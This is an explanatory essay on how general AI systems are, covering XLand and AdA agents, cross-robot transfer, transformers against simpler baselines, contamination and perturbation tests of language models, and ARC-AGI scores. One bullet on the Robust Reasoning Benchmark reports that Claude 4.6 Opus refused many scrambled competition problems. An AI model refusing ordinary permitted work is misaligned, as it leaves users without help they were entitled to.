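CoinRun suggests that agents generalize over whatever varies in training, so DeepMind varied much more. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a computer generates the landscape and the rules of the game. Goals are combinations of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow one". In hide and seek, one player is rewarded for seeing the other, and the other for staying out of sight. The agent trained on about 700,000 games, while the system kept adjusting which tasks it practiced so that they were neither too easy nor too hard.

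The main test had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of landscape and game with seven kinds of fellow player. The agent earned some reward on every task that a person could solve, but this is a low standard, because a single rewarded moment in a two-minute game meets it. The tasks were new but within the range of training, since they used the same relations, objects and types of terrain as the training tasks.

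Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of which went outside that range. The agent could sometimes cope with these, but not reliably. In one, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. In another, the agent fell into an inescapable chasm between it and its target. The training worlds had no inescapable places. The agent also failed on tasks that needed several ramps.

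Its training made new tasks easier to learn. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, it earned 39% of an upper limit on the reward without practice and 77% after about 30 minutes of fine-tuning. An agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9% and earned nothing on most tasks.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could improve at a new task without any change to its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a version of XLand with hidden rules, where two objects might vanish on contact and leave a third in their place. AdA got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, so it could experiment first and then use what it had learned. Its score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

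This experiment also directly tested the effect of variety in the training tasks. Networks trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than networks of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more. But AdA failed a hand-written task that people solved by using one object as a tool to move another. That situation was extremely rare in its training, even though the task generator produced billions of tasks.

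### What one robot learned from others

Robots are a harder case because nobody can generate billions of real trials. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot, but their experiments used data from only nine robot arms. They trained RT-2-X, a large network that had already learned from text and images on the web, and compared it with RT-2, which had the same design but was trained on robot data from Google's own robot only.

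One test covered skills that Google's robot had never practiced but that appeared in Bridge, a collection of recordings from a different robot, the WidowX. A third network trained on everything except Bridge, which makes it possible to separate the effect of broader training data from the transfer of skills recorded on the WidowX.

| Robot data in training | Success on the new skills |
| --- | --- |
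| Google's robot only | 27.3% |
| All 12 collections except Bridge | 42.8% |
| All 12 collections | 75.8% |

Training on all the collections raised the success rate by 48.5 percentage points. Without Bridge, the gain was only 15.5 points. So about a third of the gain came from the general variety of the data, and about two thirds depended on one collection in which another robot performed the skills being tested. The network without Bridge was almost as broadly trained, if we simply count collections, but it was much worse at these skills. (The division is approximate, because removing Bridge also left less data overall.)

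Bridge is good evidence that a skill can move from one robot to another. Training had already covered the skills, and only performing them on Google's robot was new. The other robots' data did not help with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time without that data and RT-2-X 61% with it. O'Neill and colleagues did not test a robot that was missing from the training data.

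Pretraining on web data seems to have mattered even more. A smaller version of RT-2-X succeeded at the new skills 48.7% of the time with this pretraining and 0% without it. Gato gained little from text and images, perhaps because two of its four new tasks had no images, whereas the robot tasks involved camera images and written instructions. A network with five billion weights may also be too big to learn from robot data alone.

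As with Gato, small networks performed worse when they trained on a wider range of tasks. A robot network with 35 million weights succeeded on 92% of trials of Google's tasks when it trained only on those, and on 73% when it trained on the whole mixture. The much larger RT-2-X succeeded on 91%. On four of five small collections, however, the small network beat the method that the collection's own creators had developed, because the mixture supplied data that the collections lacked.

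### Game and robot agents built on language models

More recent agents usually start from a model already trained on web data. *SIMA 2* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes an agent built from Gemini, the company's language and image model. The agent sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. The team trained it mostly on recordings of people playing seven commercial games and three research environments, and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its ability to reason and converse.

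The team reports that SIMA 2 generalizes robustly to new environments and contrasts it with the "brittle" agents in the Breakout tests. How new the environments were varies:

- ASKA, a Viking survival game, has different menus, graphics and rules from the training games. But it involves many of the same activities, such as gathering wood and building, and one of the training games, Valheim, is also about Viking survival.
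- Minecraft was absent from the gameplay recordings, but Gemini had learned a great deal about it from the web. The team chose it partly to see how far SIMA 2 could use that knowledge.
- Genie 3, another DeepMind model, generates photorealistic worlds on request. Their appearance was outside the range of the training games, but the team only described how SIMA 2 behaved in them and did not measure it.

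ASKA is the best test of the three. It came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data is less likely to cover it in detail. An agent that had memorized its training games would have failed to navigate ASKA's menus, so a good score there is evidence of generalization, though to a game of a familiar type.

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence ran a similar test of its robot model π0.5 in real homes that were not in the training data. Robots controlled by the model had to tidy kitchens and bedrooms, using chores similar to those in its training.

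*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026) still describes working across diverse environments and tasks as a central challenge. It defines the aim as a single agent that earns a high average reward across many environments and tasks. By that definition, XLand's agent would score well on a collection of environments if few of them had chasms.

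## One architecture on many kinds of data: transformers against simpler methods

Gato was a single transformer for hundreds of tasks, but researchers train most transformers on one kind of data, such as photographs or DNA. Transformers' wins on many kinds of data are therefore evidence of generality in the "same architecture" sense, but they are strong evidence only if simpler methods, properly tuned, would have done worse.

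### How self-attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. Most earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer instead uses self-attention, which lets every token take in information directly from every other token.

For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The value is the information that the second token contributes. If Q, K and V are tables that contain all the queries, keys and values, then

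Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, calculated by multiplying matching entries in the query and the key and adding the results. Each key has dₖ entries, and dividing by the square root of dₖ stops long keys from producing huge scores. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Take the three tokens "Rain stopped play", with keys of length 4, and suppose the query for "stopped" is (1, 1, 1, 1). (These numbers are invented, and real values are lists too.)

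| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 10 |
| stopped | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 20 |
| play | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 30 |

The new number for "stopped" is 0.665 × 10 + 0.090 × 20 + 0.245 × 30 = 15.8, with most of the weight on "Rain", which did the stopping. The network does this calculation for all three tokens at once. It runs several versions in parallel, each with different queries, keys and values, and repeats the process in each layer.

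The formula does not depend on word order. For "play stopped Rain", the result for "stopped" would still be 15.8. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added numbers marking position to each token. They computed these numbers with a fixed formula, but got nearly identical results when the network learned them instead.

A network that uses self-attention has to learn from its training data which tokens matter to one another, whereas convolution has built-in assumptions that neighbors belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The lack of these assumptions makes the design easy to reuse, but it may need more data than a specialized network to learn the same thing. Long inputs also require a lot of computation, because self-attention scores every pair of tokens, which is a million pairs for a sequence of 1,000 tokens.

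### From translation to images and proteins

The first transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several networks combined. Vaswani and colleagues also tested the transformer on one other task, finding the grammatical structure of English sentences. Trained on about 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3, against 91.7 for the best earlier parser trained on the same data. They wrote that the design "generalizes well to other tasks", a broad claim to base on one additional task that also used text. They planned to try images, audio and video next.

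Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. They turned each square of 16 × 16 pixels into one token, as Gato's developers later did, so a 224 × 224 image became 196 tokens. When they trained this Vision Transformer on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size.

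The result changed when Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their transformer on 303 million images. Their largest model then reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. BiT, a large convolutional network pretrained on the same images, had reached 87.54% with about four times as much computation. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" (inductive bias means the assumptions built into a design). They warned that the training schedule and other choices also affect how much computation a network needs.

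DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) applied attention to proteins. It predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen in a protein from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Its design differs greatly from a plain transformer. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes a new component, the Evoformer, that combines the related sequences with information about pairs of amino acids, and a new form of attention suited to three-dimensional geometry. The training also draws on evolutionary, physical and geometric constraints. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that attention is useful for proteins, but it gives little reason to think an unmodified transformer would have done as well.

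### Decision trees on tables

Much of the data in business and medicine comes in tables, with a row for each case and columns for unrelated things such as age and income. The usual method for tables is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions about one column at a time, such as whether a customer is over 40.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree methods with four neural networks, two of them transformers adapted to tables. They used 45 tables, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main tests, and tried about 400 combinations of settings on each table. The tree methods did better no matter how many combinations were tried, and the gap was still wide at the end of the search. Goldblum and colleagues found that a convolutional network could learn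 from tables, but that does not mean it could match the best method for them.

Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the data to find out what the trees were exploiting:

- Smoothing out sudden jumps in the training targets clearly hurt the trees and barely affected the networks, so the networks had probably not been learning the jumps in the first place.
- Adding columns of random numbers hurt the simpler networks more than it hurt the trees or a transformer.
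- Mixing all the columns together with a random rotation put the networks ahead of the trees. In the original tables each column means something by itself, and trees take advantage of this.

The tree-based models did better because their built-in assumptions suit tabular data, as we would expect from the no free lunch theorem.

A transformer has since reversed the result. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of TabPFN that handled tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data so that others can use it for many tasks, and TabPFN is pretrained on artificial tables. A user gives it rows with known answers and new rows, and it predicts the missing answers without further training. TabPFN is therefore general in the stronger "same trained model"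 sense, though only across tables.

Later versions widened the lead. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported beating AutoGluon at classification, where AutoGluon is a system that spends four hours tuning and combining other methods. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the model's developer, Prior Labs, ranks the TabPFN-3.5 family first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. The standard version leads a newer AutoGluon by 130 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 68% of comparisons. Every method in the top ten is either a table foundation model or a heavily optimized automatic system like AutoGluon.

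TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark that includes predictions about later dates and about new groups, such as a hospital that does not appear in the training data. But carefully tuned combinations of simple neural networks still do best on those two kinds of test and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. When Prior Labs left out the large tables, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best baselines on the date and group tests. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie in medicine.

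Prior Labs also adjusted the artificial training tables toward several kinds of data that earlier table models had handled poorly, much as Agent57's designers had worked on known failures.

TabPFN-3.5 now includes some of the assumptions that helped trees. It encodes each number partly by its rank within its column, so replacing a column with its logarithm leaves that part of the encoding unchanged. Trees are similar because they split data by whether a number is above a threshold, which depends only on order. The model also passes numbers through sine and cosine functions, which helps it pick up small differences. Grinsztajn and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that such an encoding might help networks learn irregular patterns. So a transformer can beat trees on tables, but this one did so after its developers had adapted its inputs and training data to tables.

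### Linear models in forecasting

Transformers seem well suited to forecasting, since a series of temperatures or prices is already a sequence. From 2019, researchers published several transformers for long-range forecasting, and the paper on one of them won a best-paper award at a major conference. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested five of these transformers against single-layer models, in which each future value is just a weighted sum of past values.

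The linear models won on all nine datasets, usually by 20% to 50%. Here are the squared errors on five of the datasets when the models forecast the next 96 readings. FEDformer was the best transformer on each.

| Data | Best linear model | FEDformer | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 45% |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 27% |
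| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 19% |
| Electrical equipment (ETTh1) | 0.374 | 0.376 | under 1% |

For exchange rates, simply repeating the last known value also scored 0.081.

Earlier comparisons had not shown this because of their baselines. The non-transformer methods forecast one step at a time and used each forecast as input for the next, so errors built up over a long forecast. Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the transformers' apparent advantage came from forecasting all the steps at once, which a linear model can also do.

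They also scrambled the order of the past readings. For exchange rates, this raised the linear model's error by 27% on average but barely changed the error of three transformers, so those transformers had been making almost no use of the order. On ETTh1, which has clearer cycles, scrambling raised FEDformer's error by 73%. FEDformer includes classical techniques for finding such cycles.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The linear models used 336 past readings, while the transformers used 96 because they generally did no better with more. When a plain linear model was also given only 96 readings, it did worse than FEDformer on ETTh1, with an error of 0.400. It still did much better than the transformers on exchange rates, with an error of 0.084.

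Some developers responded by changing the transformers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes changes such as patching, which groups neighboring readings into one token. Other developers pretrained large models on many series. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared nine of these models with autoregression, a method about a century old that forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of previous ones. Standard software considered only about the last five values, but Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, which turned out to be critical to the method's performance.

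Across seven datasets, tuned autoregression had an average error of 0.551 with 513 weights. MOMENT, a transformer with 385 million weights, had an error of 0.550. The best pretrained model, TTM, had 0.538, about 2% lower. (The paper's introduction says that tuned autoregression matches or beats every open-source forecasting model, which is a little too strong given TTM's result.)

Pretrained models are also supposed to forecast a series without first training on similar data. Xu and colleagues tested this by fitting autoregression only to the short history the pretrained models received. On shorter forecasts, autoregression was competitive with all of them except Toto, which was not publicly available.

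Pretrained forecasters have improved since then. In September 2026 Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5, a model for tables, beat the company's own specialized forecasting model on the fev-bench benchmark without extra training on time series. But this compares two of the company's own models, so it doesn't show how large the advantage of pretrained forecasters over well-tuned autoregression has become.

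### DNA and satellite images

Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of test in two other fields that had adopted foundation models. Their baseline was a convolutional network trained only on data from the task. An automatic search chose the size and spacing of the network's filters for each task.

In genomics, the baseline averaged 0.761 over 18 tasks, such as recognizing the stretches of DNA that control genes. The best foundation model, Caduceus, averaged 0.725, and the best transformer averaged 0.700 despite pretraining on 174 billion letters of DNA. In satellite imaging, the foundation model DOFA, pretrained on eight million images, narrowly beat the baseline, 78.8 to 77.9 over nine tasks.

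Many developers in these fields had compared their models only with other foundation models, which Xu and colleagues call a "comparison echo chamber". Skipping the older methods had been reasonable in language processing, where the pretrained transformer BERT had already beaten them by a wide margin, but nobody had shown a similar lead in genomics or satellite imaging.

This evidence about transformers is somewhat indirect. Caduceus and TTM are not transformers, so Xu and colleagues were mainly testing whether pretraining helps in specialized fields. It helped somewhat more when they allowed only a fifth of the usual training data. Two foundation models then beat the baseline in genomics, and one did in each of the other fields. Researchers also use genomics models to explore DNA, and a prediction benchmark doesn't measure how useful they are for that.

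### Predicting the effect of changing two genes

Several groups have pretrained transformers on measurements from millions of cells, hoping that the models would learn how genes affect one another. A biologist could then predict the effect of switching a gene on or off without doing the experiment. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five such foundation models and two other deep learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

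The main dataset came from an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effect of the remaining 62 pairs on the activity of other genes. The baseline added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale and used no data on pairs. For example, if gene A alone doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B alone triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase.

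All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. Only about 4% of the effects in the data differed detectably from the baseline's prediction, and none of the seven found those exceptions better than a baseline that predicted no change.

Developers of three of the models had also claimed that their models could predict the effect of genes missing from the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested two of these models and several others on three more datasets. None consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that predicted the average effect of all the genes in training. The best performer was a linear model pretrained on experiments that had altered genes in a different type of cell. Pretraining on unaltered cells helped only a little.

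The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, although the models' developers were asked to check its code. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer also beat the leading deep learning models with a simple method, and *Systema* found simple averages about as good as established methods across ten datasets. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, points to newer benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

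### A language model with frozen weights

So far every new kind of data has meant new training. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) made the bolder claim that most of a transformer trained on text could work on other data unchanged. They took GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and froze its attention layers and most of the rest. They trained only about 0.1% of the weights, mainly in the parts that read the input and produce the answer.

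"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" tested a language model with most of its weights frozen on seven tasks, including arithmetic, image recognition and classifying proteins by shape. It reported that the frozen model performed about as well as fully trained transformers. On small photographs, the frozen model scored 72.1% and the fully trained one 70.3%. The paper suggested that a language model's attention layers might be suited to "efficient universal computation".

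But the comparison was not like for like. The photograph result, for instance, compared a frozen 36-layer model with a fully trained one that had only three layers, because fully training larger networks had been unstable. Some of the other scores came from earlier papers.

*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the tasks within months. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate, 0.001, on nearly all tasks. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for every version of the network and kept the best. They also fixed the arithmetic task, where the released code had cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets, which made many impossible to solve.

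| Task | Frozen, random weights | Frozen, pretrained on text | Fully trained from random weights | Fully trained after text pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested arithmetic | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Small photographs | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| The photographs as single gray pixels | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

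The frozen language model lost to full training on all four tasks, by a wide margin on three. At a learning rate of 0.001, full training was close to failing, while the frozen model still worked. On the photographs fed in one pixel at a time, any lower learning rate tested would have reversed the original result.

Training on text can sometimes give a network a useful start on another kind of data, though it doesn't produce a universal engine that needs only a new input and output. The frozen model did better on every task with text pretraining than with random weights. For the fully trained network, text pretraining clearly helped on the single-pixel photographs but made little difference on the other three tasks.

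### Architecture, data or computation

The Vision Transformer overtook convolutional networks only after pretraining on a huge number of images, so it is unclear how much of its success was due to the transformer. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) compares NFNet, a convolutional network pretrained on about four billion labeled images, with published results for transformers.

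| Network | Type | Pretraining (thousands of core hours, estimated) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The four networks are within 0.25 percentage points of one another. The best NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8%, so larger-scale pretraining added more than three points. Smith and colleagues concluded that computation and data matter most for any sensibly designed network, and that their work supported Sutton's "bitter lesson". The comparison is approximate, because the transformers trained on a slightly smaller version of the image collection and training hours depend on the type of chip.

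*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had found much the same with another convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which did as well as or better than transformers of similar size. In 2020, the Vision Transformer had beaten BiT with the same images and less computation. Later convolutional networks closed that gap, so the lead reflected the particular networks available at the time, not a limit of convolution. Something similar may be true of proteins. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which convolutional networks did as well as transformers when both were pretrained on protein sequences.

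More data and computation are not enough by themselves, though. The content of the data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. Two forecasting transformers mostly made smaller errors when Zeng and colleagues trained them on one year of traffic data instead of the full training set. In the gene experiments, pretraining on millions of ordinary cells helped less than pretraining a linear model on a much smaller set of relevant experiments. TabPFN improved partly because its developers made the artificial tables more like real ones.

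Transformers may still have a practical advantage that accuracy tables don't measure. Smith and colleagues note that engineers can use similar transformer components for several kinds of data, which makes it easier to build a single network that takes both text and images. They tested only image classification, so matching a transformer on photographs doesn't show that convolution would work as well for combining text and images, or for language alone.

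## One language model on tasks it was not built for

A language model can attempt a new task with no change to its weights, as long as someone can put the task into words. Gato could do hundreds of tasks, but it had trained on nearly all of them. Language models are therefore a much better test of generality in the "same trained model" sense, but the results can be hard to interpret because their training text includes a lot of what people have published, including many tests and their answers.

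### What next-word prediction trains

Pretraining a language model reduces the same kind of error as training Gato did, the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the network gave each token. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the error, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The error can therefore fall most on the tokens the network predicts badly.

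A language model can predict from grammar alone that a name follows "The capital of Peru is", but it needs some geography to predict which name. It needs arithmetic to continue "38 + 45 =" and knowledge of two languages to complete a half-finished entry in a phrase book. Nobody sets these up as separate tasks. People have written down examples of each, so a single measure of prediction error covers them all.

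Memorizing also lowers the error. A network trained many times on "38 + 45 = 83" can predict 83 without being able to add, and its error on that line will be as low as that of a network that can add. Most of the later arguments about language models are about whether a model memorized the answers or learned to do the task.

### GPT-3 and prompting

Before 2020, developers usually pretrained one network and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, often on thousands of labeled examples. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), OpenAI's GPT-2 showed that one language model could potentially do several tasks without fine-tuning. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, made this practical.

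OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports tests of GPT-3 under three conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. On some tasks it matched or beat systems that developers had fine-tuned for those tasks, but it struggled on others.

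GPT-3 changed what people were claiming because it did all its tasks with the same weights. A pretrained network that needs fine-tuning for every task is a reusable starting point, and each task ends up with its own trained system.

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit addition problems right but only 9% of five-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 was not simply looking up sums. But its low score on five-digit problems shows that it had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

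How can a network pick up a task from a few examples without any training? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that it works out which of the tasks in its pretraining data the prompt resembles:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over possible tasks. Suppose the prompt is "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Canada:". This could be a list of capitals or of largest cities. If the two are equally likely, Ottawa and Toronto each get a probability of 0.5. Now add "Australia: Canberra" to the list, and suppose this line is 50 times as likely in a list of capitals. The probability of Ottawa rises to 50/51, or 98%, and no weight has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

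Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with known hidden concepts, and the networks did learn from examples in this way. So did LSTMs, an older type of network, so the ability doesn't depend on the transformer. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 works the same way, but if GPT-3 does, a prompt mostly selects among skills the model learned in pretraining, and the model's breadth comes from the breadth of its training text.

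### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 Microsoft paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They had used an early version of the model for months and pointed to how it performed, without special prompting, in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology.

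"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 on odd tasks invented for the paper, because the model might have memorized standard tests. The researchers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and had it prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. When they removed the horn from the drawing's code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, it added one in roughly the right place. The paper also discusses GPT-4's failures at length, such as mistakes in short sums when it had to answer immediately.

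Outsiders could not repeat the work because Microsoft had used a version of the model that OpenAI never released. The researchers also picked the tasks themselves and admitted that their approach was informal. One striking answer shows that a model can do something, but not how often it would succeed on similar questions.

Contamination was the more serious objection. The programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems he tried from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, but none of ten recent easy ones, which suggests that it had memorized the old solutions. But Bubeck and colleagues had tested GPT-4 on 100 recent problems from another site, LeetCode, and it solved 38% of them on the first attempt, about as many as the site's human users. I think the two results suggest that GPT-4 could write new programs of a familiar kind, but that its scores on old problems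 greatly exaggerated how well it could do this.

### The same problem with the details changed

One way to test a model without seeing its training data is to change a familiar task slightly. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) with tasks such as addition in base 9, where 46 + 35 is 82 instead of 81. They used separate questions to check that the model had understood the altered rule. GPT-4 and other models usually passed this check, but did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary versions. Most still did better than chance.

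A lower score in base 9 shows that a model's skill at ordinary addition depended partly on practice in base 10. It doesn't prove that the model was only repeating memorized answers, because people would also make more mistakes in base 9.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a new set of human-written problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 percentage points, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k, so it kept more than four fifths of its score. The leading models of the time lost little.

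*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by Apple researchers, used templates to vary the names and numbers in 100 of the problems. Adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy the most, by as much as 65% for one model. In one example, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

These scores describe models that are now long out of date. More recent tests give a mixed picture:

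- Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, for instance by reversing every word, and told the models how to decode it. GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Models with openly available weights lost up to 54% on average. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts.
- *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that models handled made-up logical operators as accurately as familiar ones, if they could write long enough answers.
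- In *MemoReason* (2026), researchers replaced the familiar names and numbers in documents with fictitious ones. When this changed the right answer, all nine models did significantly worse. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from 6.0 points worse to 1.5 points better.
- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that eleven leading models would give the stock solution to a well-known puzzle after someone had changed the puzzle.

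The scrambled competition problems test whether a model can handle strange formatting. They don't rule out contamination, since a model that has decoded a problem may still reproduce a memorized answer. The fictitious documents are a better test of memory, and their results suggest that familiarity still gives models an advantage.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on 4,473 variants of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models handled rewording and typing errors well. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and they usually calculated an answer even when a question rested on an impossible premise. The four included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

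### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Giving every problem its own rule is a more thorough precaution against recall. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, on this principle in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids and asks for the missing half of another pair. The rule might be to color in every enclosed area. The tasks use no language and rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. People take about 30 seconds per task.

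*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that language models that answered immediately did badly on the grids even as they grew larger, and still did in March 2026. Scores rose when models began to write out long reasoning before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, used the same format but required several steps of reasoning and took people about 300 seconds per task.

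The table combines the foundation's contest results with commercial models' scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware and are tested on different hidden tasks, so the first three rows are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | — | — |
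| 2024 | Best contest result | 53.5% | — | — |
| 2025 | Contest winner | — | 24% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Higher scores were expensive at first. The 2025 contest winner spent $0.20 per task. According to ARC Prize, in December 2025 a score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 cost $2.20 per task, and a score of 54% cost $30 per task.

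The foundation doubts that the scores on the first two versions of ARC reflect pure reasoning. When its staff tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors ARC uses for those numbers, so it had evidently been trained on ARC data. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones, until hardly any of the hidden tasks are really unfamiliar.

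A result from the 2026 contest supports the same conclusion. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored lower, though on different hidden tasks. No one would call a network that small generally intelligent, so a narrow method must be able to solve about a third of ARC-AGI-2.

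### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colors and has a handful of actions. It gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to work out what the actions do and how to win, over at least six levels that build on one another. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people, so blind trial and error scores low. DQN, by contrast, had weeks of practice on each Atari game. The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

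In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Opus 5, which also completed five demonstration games that no model had beaten. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

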